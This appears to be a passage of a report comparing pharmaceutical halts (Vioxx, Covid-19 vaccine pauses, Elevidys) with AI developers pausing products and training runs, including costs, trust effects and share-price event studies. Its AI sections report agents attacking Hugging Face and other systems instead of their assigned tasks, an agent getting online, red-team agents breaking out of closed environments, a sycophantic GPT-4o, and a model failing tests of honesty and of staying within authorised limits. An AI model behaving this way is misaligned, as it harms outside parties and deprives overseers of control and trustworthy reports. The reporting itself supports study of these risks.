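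The FDA's caution may also have causes other than blame. *Drug Evaluations* attributes the bias to the testing rules, which limit the chance of approving a bad drug but do little to limit the chance of rejecting a good one. Officials with no fear of blame would still be cautious if they followed such rules. Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, whose analysis FEE praises, calculated how strict the rules should be. A standard trial lets a useless drug pass 2.5% of the time. They would accept about 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2% for prostate cancer. By their calculation, the usual standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, which fear of approving a bad drug doesn't explain alone.

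The type of error may also depend on who applies. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* presents a model in which a company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and tests the model on FDA approvals. In the model, when testing is short, wrong approvals are more likely for large companies and wrong rejections are more likely for small ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. An official who feared only wrong approvals would have to watch some applicants much more closely than others.

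### After approval

Once a drug is on sale, patients keep taking it unless somebody acts. Stopping it may also show that approving it was a mistake, which gives the people who approved it a reason to hesitate.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published the next year, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA changed the label in 2002, but Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a trial showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on a placebo. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

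Within two months, senators publicly questioned the FDA about this miss. Graham told them that the division that approves a drug tends to obstruct later action against it. Yet in February 2005, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return, because some patients with severe pain did badly on anything else. Merck never brought it back. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, though no executive went to prison.

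### AstraZeneca in Europe, March 2021

Denmark paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021 after a woman who had received it died of blood clots. Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, responded in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that it saw no evidence of a causal link. Doctors had reported 30 cases of clots among more than 5 million vaccinated Europeans, no more than usual for that many people.

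Four days later the same regulator recommended that Germany pause too. By then, Germany had given 1.6 million vaccinations, and the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) knew of six women and one man, aged about 20 to 50, who had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain 4 to 16 days after vaccination. SABC News' *Germany pauses AstraZeneca COVID-19 shots as a precaution* reported that three of the seven had died.

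The regulator's two statements are consistent because they concern different dangers. Clots in general were no more common than usual, but this rare kind, which came with a shortage of platelets, was more common. The regulator expected about one case by chance in that many people over two weeks. If the true average is one, there would be seven or more cases by chance only about once in 12,000 such periods. Regulators watch for many illnesses at once, so a chance cluster of at least one of them is much less surprising than that, but seven cases was still a strong signal.

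Most countries that paused resumed after about a week. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. It called a link to unusual clots possible but not proven, after reviewing 25 cases among about 20 million vaccinated people, according to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). The next day, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca safety assessment result* (2021) put the German rate of these clots at about one in 100,000, roughly twice the rate on the day of the pause. Doctors now knew what to look for and had probably reported cases they would otherwise have missed.

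The danger turned out to be real. *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (European Medicines Agency, 2021) describes a longer review in April that covered 86 cases of the clots, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people. The agency then listed the clots as a very rare side effect. Denmark and Norway never resumed using the vaccine, and many other countries limited it to older people, who faced more danger from Covid-19 and seemed less likely to get the clots.

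Critics blamed the regulators for a false halt. The World Health Organization had recommended continuing to use the vaccine, and many experts said the pause would needlessly damage confidence during an epidemic. Years later, British families of people who had suffered clots sued AstraZeneca, blaming the company for a missed halt.

### Johnson & Johnson in the United States, April 2021

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six recipients developed the same kind of clot. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that a review found 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses by 21 April. All 15 patients were women, 13 were under 50, and three had died.

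On 23 April, the CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about the clots. The four who voted no wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The advisers had seen estimates that using the vaccine for another six months, at half the earlier rate, would prevent 586 to 1,435 Covid-19 deaths and cause about 26 cases of clots.

Those estimates also give a rough upper limit on the deaths the pause caused. At the earlier rate, about 1.1 million people would have received the vaccine in those ten days. If none of them had ever been vaccinated, between about 65 and 160 more people would have died of Covid-19, while the pause would have prevented two or three cases of clots. The actual number of additional deaths was surely much lower, since most people could wait ten days or get another brand.

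The pause also drew doctors' attention to how to treat these clots. Doctors often give heparin for clots, but MacNeil and colleagues say patients with this kind shouldn't get it. A warning alone might have taught doctors this too, though probably fewer would have noticed it.

KFF Health News' *How the J&J Pause Affects the Total Vaccination Effort* reports that state officials voiced worries that pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine would harden resistance to vaccination. But Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, cites a poll in which 91% of Americans had heard of the pause, and 88% of those called it responsible. This fits the hurricane evidence that people tolerate official caution when it causes them little trouble.

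### Did the pauses damage trust?

The paused vaccines lost support. In a poll cited by Jacobson, the share of Americans who considered Johnson & Johnson's vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% after the authorities announced the pause, while the figures for Pfizer's and Moderna's stayed close to 60%. In another poll, cited by MacNeil and colleagues, willingness to get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% to 19%.

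Italy paused AstraZeneca's vaccine for four days, and a fifth of the people who had booked it cancelled. *Climbing the 'ladder of intrusiveness'* reviews studies that found injections stayed lower for weeks after the authorities said the vaccine was safe.

The news of the clots would have caused part of this loss even without a pause. Britain never stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine, but concern about its safety rose there too. The polls can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the danger that prompted it.

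Researchers disagree about whether the pauses made people more reluctant to have any Covid-19 vaccine. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared the change in vaccinations in 19 countries that paused with the change in nine that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. The share of adults with at least one dose fell by 0.52 percentage points in the countries that paused, relative to the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

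*Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to people's stated intentions. It analysed answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries, 17 of which had paused. Hesitancy rose by five to seven points more in the countries that paused than in the others.

Both findings could be true. Agosti and colleagues' data end on 28 March, less than two weeks after most of the pauses, while Jain and Lorgelly followed vaccinations into May. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, tracked intentions week by week and found that hesitancy rose by about four points, but the rise was mostly gone after a week. Vaccines were also scarce in Europe that spring. If one person turned down a dose, someone else in the queue would take it, so refusals might not have reduced the number of vaccinations.

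Jain and Lorgelly's result also doesn't rule out a fairly large fall, because their p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Both comparisons may understate the harm, because people in countries that didn't pause knew that neighbouring countries had. Carrieri and colleagues cite a study of eight Western countries in which part of the rise in hesitancy was a response to pauses abroad.

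The American studies have a different problem, which is that the unvaccinated group becomes more hesitant on average as willing people get vaccinated, even if nobody changes their mind. CMU Delphi's *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension* (2021) found that the share of unvaccinated people who worried about side effects rose from 22% to 29% after the pause. The same rise would occur if 22 out of 100 unvaccinated people were worried at first and 24 of the other 78 then got vaccinated, since 22 out of 76 is 29%. Among all respondents, including the vaccinated, CMU Delphi found only a small bump.

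The same difficulty affects *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022), an online survey of 56,193 unvaccinated adults. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This is not what one would expect if the pause had frightened people.

Interviewing the same people twice avoids the problem. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that the attitudes of 1,143 unvaccinated people interviewed this way stayed stable or became slightly more favourable. But the second interviews took place within a week of the announcement, so they can't show what happened later.

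Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, reaches a much gloomier conclusion, estimating that the pause led to 11 million fewer Americans being vaccinated by mid-June and perhaps 500 extra deaths from Covid-19. Vaccination slowed sharply after the pause, but Kohler had no similar country without a pause for comparison, so the estimate depends on his model of how fast vaccination would otherwise have continued. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown to a shortage of people willing to be vaccinated. It is hard to rule out either explanation without a comparison group, though the repeat interviews favour the shortage.

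Average results can hide a loss of trust among people who already had little. Carrieri and colleagues found that hesitancy rose by more than eight points among people with low trust in science, compared with those with high trust, who barely reacted. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a large Census Bureau survey and found no change in how many Americans were hesitant, but more concern about safety among those who already were. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) found that intentions in the Netherlands did not change, but trust in the government's campaign fell slightly.

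Each of these studies covers a single short pause in countries with other vaccines available. South Africa also paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine that April, and Absolutely Maybe, a blog on the research, notes that this was a serious setback because people there had so few alternatives. The studies can't show what a fifth or tenth pause would do, when a cry-wolf effect would be most likely.

### Three earlier halts

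In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine flu virus. Officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and President Gerald Ford asked for a vaccine for every American. About 45 million people had received it by mid-December, but no pandemic came. The government then halted vaccination because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most people recover. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all.

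The halt was correct because, with no epidemic to prevent, even a small risk from the vaccine was too high. Critics attacked the decision to start mass vaccination, and in 1977 the new administration removed David Sencer, the CDC director who had argued for it. His case is some evidence that officials can lose their jobs for taking precautions against a danger that never arrives. However, the vaccinations also injured people, which stopping an AI system wouldn't usually do.

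RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The CDC recommended suspending it in July 1999 after 15 reports of intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Studies put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year, and doctors could usually treat a blocked bowel, so suspending the vaccine and continuing to use it were both defensible in the United States.

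Rotavirus killed more than 400,000 children a year worldwide. In a poor country where it killed one child in 200, a vaccine that prevented even half of those deaths would have saved 25 children for every case of intussusception it caused. But health ministers were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and replacements didn't arrive until 2006. Hardly anyone blamed American officials for the deaths in the meantime. It was not their job to decide for other countries, and nobody could identify the children the vaccine would have saved.

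Biogen Idec and Elan suspended Tysabri, their treatment for multiple sclerosis, in February 2005, three months after its approval, because two patients had developed a rare brain infection and one had died. A review found a third case, which put the risk at about one in 1,000. Patients pleaded for the drug at a public hearing, and in June 2006 the FDA allowed it back for people who joined a monitoring programme.

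The danger was real, and hundreds of patients have since developed the infection. But Tysabri slows a disabling disease, and doctors later learned to identify the people most at risk with a blood test. The halt gave the companies time to look for further cases, and patients who understood the risk could then accept it. Biogen's shares lost over 40% of their value in a day, and investors sued over what the company had told them beforehand.

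### Two halts in 2025

Elevidys is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys muscle in children and usually kills them as young adults. In March and June 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* reports that a third patient died after receiving an experimental Sarepta gene therapy for a different disease.

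On 18 July, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying it saw no new danger for patients who could still walk, but agreed three days later. On 28 July, the FDA said those patients could have the drug again. Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA division responsible for gene therapies, left the agency the next day.

Of these cases, Prasad's departure comes closest to an official losing a job over a halt. The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages had attacked him for keeping a treatment from dying boys. But the activist Laura Loomer had also publicised his past praise for left-wing politicians, so the halt may not have been the main reason he left. He returned within two weeks, though BioSpace reports that he had left again by mid-2026.

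The halt was partly vindicated. In November 2025, the FDA added its strongest warning to the drug and limited it to patients aged four or over who can walk, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta's DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*. About half of patients with the disease can't walk, and Sarepta is testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system would make Elevidys safe enough for them. In patients who can walk, Sarepta says the therapy slowed the loss of movement by 70% or more over three years. But the company compared treated patients with patients outside the trial, because everyone in the placebo group had switched to the therapy after the first year.

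The consequences lasted longer for Sarepta than for Prasad. The company laid off about 500 employees in July 2025, and its quarterly revenue from Elevidys fell from $375 million in early 2025 to $102 million a year later, according to Sarepta Therapeutics (2026). *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the company replaced its chief executive that July. Both the deaths and the halt had reduced sales, so these losses don't show what a false halt would have cost.

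The other case is Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes that causes fever and severe joint pain. Ixchiq contains a weakened live virus. In May 2025, the FDA and CDC recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over after 17 reports of serious illness worldwide, including two deaths. The FDA lifted the pause on 6 August with a stronger warning, which made the pause look like a false alarm. On 22 August it suspended the vaccine's licence, citing four more serious cases and the death from brain inflammation of a patient in whom doctors had found the vaccine virus.

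The FDA lifted the pause while Prasad was away and suspended the vaccine after he returned, so the change in who was deciding may have mattered as much as the four new cases. The vaccine was dangerous for at least some older people, but its benefit depends on where a person lives. An American tourist may have little chance of catching chikungunya, while a resident of Réunion, the French island where an epidemic had infected tens of thousands of people that year, faced a serious risk. European regulators kept the vaccine available. The dispute stayed mostly between the FDA and Valneva, the maker of Ixchiq, and caused far less public anger than the halt of Elevidys.

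### Dangers that are real but rare

| Product | Estimated risk | What happened to it | Who drew the most blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccine | 1 in 100,000 | Never resumed | Officials, for starting the programme |
| RotaShield | 1 in 10,000 infants | Withdrawn | Hardly anyone |
| Vioxx | About 7 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 users a year | Withdrawn late | Merck and the FDA, for the miss |
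| Tysabri | 1 in 1,000 at first | Returned with monitoring | Biogen, for what it had told investors |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | About 1 in 100,000 | Resumed in most countries, often only for older people | Regulators, for pausing; later the company, for injuries |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 1 in 140,000 women under 50 | Resumed with a warning | Officials, for pausing |
| Elevidys | 2 deaths among more than 800 patients | Resumed for patients who can walk | Prasad, for the halt; Sarepta, for the deaths |
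| Ixchiq | Uncertain | Licence suspended in the United States | No one person |

The danger was real in all eight cases, so none of the halts was a false alarm under a literal reading of the four outcomes. Yet regulators put several of the products back on the market after confirming the danger. A halt should be judged by whether the product does more harm than good compared with what people would use instead.

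On the Johnson & Johnson figures, continuing vaccination was better for women in both age groups, but only narrowly for the younger one. Among women aged 18 to 49, a million doses would cause about seven cases of clots. If one in five was fatal, as among the first 15 patients, clots would cause about 1.4 deaths, while the doses would prevent six deaths from Covid-19. Among women of 50 and over, a million doses would cause about 0.2 deaths and prevent 394.

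Those figures compare the vaccine with no vaccine. If a 30-year-old woman could get Pfizer's vaccine the same week, Johnson & Johnson's would offer her almost no extra benefit, and even 1.4 deaths per million would be a reason to stop giving it to her. Halting the vaccine could therefore be correct in a country with plenty of alternatives but a false halt in South Africa, even though the danger was the same. In May 2022, when other vaccines were plentiful, the FDA limited Johnson & Johnson's to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another one.

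A short pause can also be right before anyone knows how common the danger is. In April 2021, officials couldn't be sure that doctors had recognised and reported every case of clotting. If the true rate had been one in 1,000, a million doses would have caused about 200 deaths from clots, far more than the six deaths the vaccine would prevent among younger women but fewer than the 394 it would prevent among older women. Since the first six patients were all women under 50, officials could have paused the vaccine for younger women and kept giving it to everyone else.

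## AI products and training runs stopped by their developers

AI developers, unlike drug regulators, have mostly halted their own products. A developer that stops a system bears the loss of sales or research. It also has to answer for the fault behind the halt, usually in the same week, so people can easily blame the halt for damage the fault had already done.

### Three early withdrawals

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours. Critics asked why the company hadn't expected Twitter users to do this, but hardly anyone complained about the shutdown.

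In November 2022, Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew it after three days. Scientists had shown that the model invented references and wrote plausible nonsense. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the halt, complaining sarcastically that people could no longer have fun misusing the demonstration. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up and was an enormous success. Its success lends LeCun's view some support, although Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who have little use for an unreliable one. Researchers could still download the model, so the halt took little away.

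On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people. Gemini had drawn Black and Asian people in the uniforms of Nazi Germany, because Google had tuned it to show a variety of people and hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. Commentators accused Google of political bias, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of Gemini's responses completely unacceptable. The rest of Gemini kept running, and some paying users could make images of people again six months later. As with Tay, people were angry about what the system had done rather than the halt.

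### Removing a fault or removing a favourite

In December 2024, an AI feature that summarised news alerts on Apple's iPhones showed BBC readers a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and press organisations asked Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple first promised clearer labels, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025. Readers lost almost nothing because they still got the original alerts, and the BBC welcomed the decision. The only fair complaint was that Apple had taken a month to act. The summaries returned later that year with a warning.

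On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. It admitted afterwards that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. Most of the criticism was about OpenAI's missed chance to halt the update before release.

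The reaction was very different in August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying customers. The company retired it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again.

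In April, users got back a version they already liked, but in August they lost GPT-4o, for which many of them saw no substitute. Patients were in a similar position when a drug company withdrew the only treatment that suited them. Danger was not OpenAI's reason for retiring GPT-4o, so this was not a halt in the sense used here, but it shows how users may react to one.

The warmth that users missed in GPT-4o in August was close to what critics had called flattery in April. Later that August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the parents are right, OpenAI restored a dangerous model because users protested.

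### Reading a share price

Newspapers often put a price on a withdrawal by reporting how far the company's shares fell. Economists use a method called an event study to check whether the news really moved the price. They choose an event window, which is the few days in which investors could have learned the news and reacted. From the previous months of trading, they estimate what the shares would have done anyway. The difference on each day is the abnormal return:

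abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their usual drift. The economists add up the abnormal returns over the window and compare the total with the shares' ordinary ups and downs.

The table applies this to Alphabet, Google's parent company, around the Gemini pause. For simplicity, α is 0 and β is 1, and the market is the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

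| Trading day in 2024 | Alphabet | Market | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 February (the pause) | +1.1% | +2.1% | −1.0% |
| Friday 23 February | −0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Monday 26 February | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0% |

Alphabet's shares rose on the day of the pause, but the market rose about 1 percentage point more because the chip maker Nvidia had reported excellent results the evening before. That gap is not unusual if Alphabet's daily return typically differs from the market's by about 1.5 points. The gap on the following Monday was unusually large, and the fall in Alphabet's shares took roughly $80 billion off the company's value. However, Google didn't halt anything that day. Over the weekend, people had been sharing strange written answers from Gemini, and analysts were asking whether customers would still trust Google's AI.

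The pause would therefore appear to have caused a loss of about 5% if measured over three days, but would show no clear effect if measured over one. Most of the loss probably came from the fault. Within a month, the shares had risen above their pre-pause price, helped by a report that Apple might use Gemini.

Adjusting a share-price change for the market's movement doesn't remove the effect of other news about the same company. Apple's shares fell about 4% on the day it suspended its news summaries, but investors also learned that day that Apple had lost its lead in Chinese smartphone sales, which matters far more to its profits than a free feature does.

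A fall in a company's share price on the day it halts a product can misrepresent what the halt cost, even if no other news affected the price. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that a product has a fault that will cost its maker $4 billion, so they value the company at $2 billion less. The company then halts the product, which confirms the fault, costs $0.2 billion in sales and reduces the eventual damage to $3 billion. The company is now worth $3.2 billion less than it would be without the fault, so its value falls by another $1.2 billion. A newspaper would report that fall as the cost of halting, but the halt saved the company $0.8 billion, because the fault would otherwise have cost it $4 billion.

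### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and because it was concerned about GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused some of the work on Astra and had voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

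OpenAI announced its two-week training pause, and the longer hold on its largest planned run, on 18 August. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, nevertheless called the move an "indefinite training halt". A company that pauses only part of its work may therefore get the same reaction as one that stops completely.

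OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the delay became public. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have released the model, so the length of the delay is unclear.

OpenAI offered some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. It built a test resembling the one in which the Hugging Face attack began, with targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. With safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they can't show how much of the improvement came from taking more time.

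### A second pause and a cancelled release

After an agent got online on 20 September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake.) The halt lasted at most 11 days, and the company resumed work on 1 October without internet access. It announced the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders would have thought the pause was still in effect.

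OpenAI used the halt to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found flaws nobody at the company had known about, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Unlike most halts, this one therefore produced some evidence about the danger.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment (how well it does what people intend), including honesty. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised limits and at telling users what it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

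OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had planned to release the earlier model in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. They could use the original Astra in the meantime.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic took a similar step with less publicity. In a 31 August post, it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models, too, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

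The disclosure seemed at odds with what Anthropic had told reporters earlier that month. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause may already have been in force. The two pauses differed in scope, so the claim wasn't necessarily false, but it shows that a company can hope to gain by presenting a rival's halt as a sign of weakness.

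Meta's halt became public only afterwards, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 15 September that the company had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) calls it a personal AI agent. Zuckerberg gave no dates for the delay and didn't describe the danger. He cited the delay to argue that each company could slow down without waiting for the whole industry to agree.

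Meta is publicly traded, but an event study of this delay would be impossible because investors didn't know about it at the time. When a company says months later that it delayed a product for safety, outsiders also can't tell whether the product was late for ordinary reasons. Zuckerberg offered Meta as an example of restraint four weeks after PYMNTS ran the August headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

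### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI has not published the cost of the pauses. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The fault caused this expense, and OpenAI would have had to pay it even without the pauses.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips. If the pause left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, it would have cost roughly $100 million. The pause may have affected fewer chips or more, and OpenAI could have used them for other work. The estimate also leaves out the researchers' lost time, which might have been worth more than the computing, and any sales lost to the delay.

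Running the new monitoring system is a third kind of cost. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. This expense continues after the halt ends, and a company that installed the same system without pausing would also pay it.

The delay doesn't seem to have driven many users away. Nine hours after OpenAI released Astra, Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* counted 36 million views of the announcement and called the release the company's most successful launch in years. A week later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra's popularity was leaving it short of computing capacity. Views don't measure sales, and a launch in early August might have done even better. But OpenAI probably wouldn't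 have had to turn away new subscribers if it had lost many customers to the delay.

Some of the burden has fallen on users, through small false halts. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would occasionally interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's interface for software developers stops. Each of these users loses a little time, and few will have a public platform from which to complain.

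### Praise, suspicion and rivals

Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it great news that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd to debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

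Developers usually get less credit than this for a correct halt. OpenAI itself had described the failed tests, and after the summer's attacks people could easily imagine what an agent that ignored its limits might do. But without the test results, outsiders couldn't tell whether the danger justified the halt.

Others doubted the companies' motives, as critics of the GPT-2 announcement had in 2019. In a headline, Siddiqui accused OpenAI of exploiting fears of rogue AI and mocked its promises as childish. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see, and that governments should set enforceable rules. They complained that OpenAI had done too little, or that it was taking credit for what it should have done anyway, but neither thought it should have kept going.

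The clearest opposition was to slowing the whole industry. Trump had said the United States wouldn't be putting on the brakes, and ETV Bharat reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety was an engineering problem that didn't require a slowdown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Huang also said companies shouldn't release products they weren't confident were safe, so he wasn't objecting to decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra.

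Rivals kept working during OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic had already cited this kind of competition in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It argued that less careful developers could overtake a careful one that paused. OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can survive a pause of a few weeks, but it offers little evidence about a six-month pause, during which competitors might release two or three new models.

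### Companies without a share price

OpenAI is privately held, so it has no daily share price, but investors value it when it raises money. In February 2026 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. In November OpenAI was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. All of OpenAI's pauses happened between these dates, so they evidently didn't ruin it. But its value might have risen further without them, and a comparison over nine months can't isolate the effect of events that lasted a few weeks.

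SoftBank's shares are a possible substitute, since the company is due to own about 13% of OpenAI. They fell by about 11% on Monday 14 September. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to calls for a slowdown in AI made two days earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The German financial report *SoftBank-Aktie unter Druck* (2026) attributes it to an interview published the same day as Amodei's calls, in which Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market that year. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank had borrowed $11.87 billion more to invest in OpenAI.

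Comparing SoftBank with similar companies helps only a little in separating the two explanations. Five Asian chip companies fell by 1% to 6% that day, or 3.8% on average, and SoftBank fell about 7 points more. But a slowdown in AI would hurt chip companies too, so subtracting their losses removes much of the effect of the slowdown calls and leaves mostly the effect of news about SoftBank and OpenAI, such as OpenAI not listing. The two explanations were also connected, because Altman gave the safety debate as his reason for not listing.

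OpenAI didn't stop anything that weekend, so none of this measures the effect of a halt. A better test would look at SoftBank's shares around 18 August and 28 September, when the public learned of actual halts. Even then, the share price would reflect SoftBank's debts and other investments as well as OpenAI.

Anthropic had no share price during its summer pause either. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its shares first traded on 19 November and closed that day 17% above the offer price. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that the company's prospectus had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic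 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Investors may have bought the shares because they trusted this promise, didn't believe it or hadn't thought about it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He considers its 45% revenue growth in the third quarter disappointing for the company. The summer pause fell in that quarter, but he attributes the weaker growth to unpopular models and strong competition from Astra. He estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered Anthropic's value by about 4%. Such markets could give a rough price for a private company if enough people trade in them.

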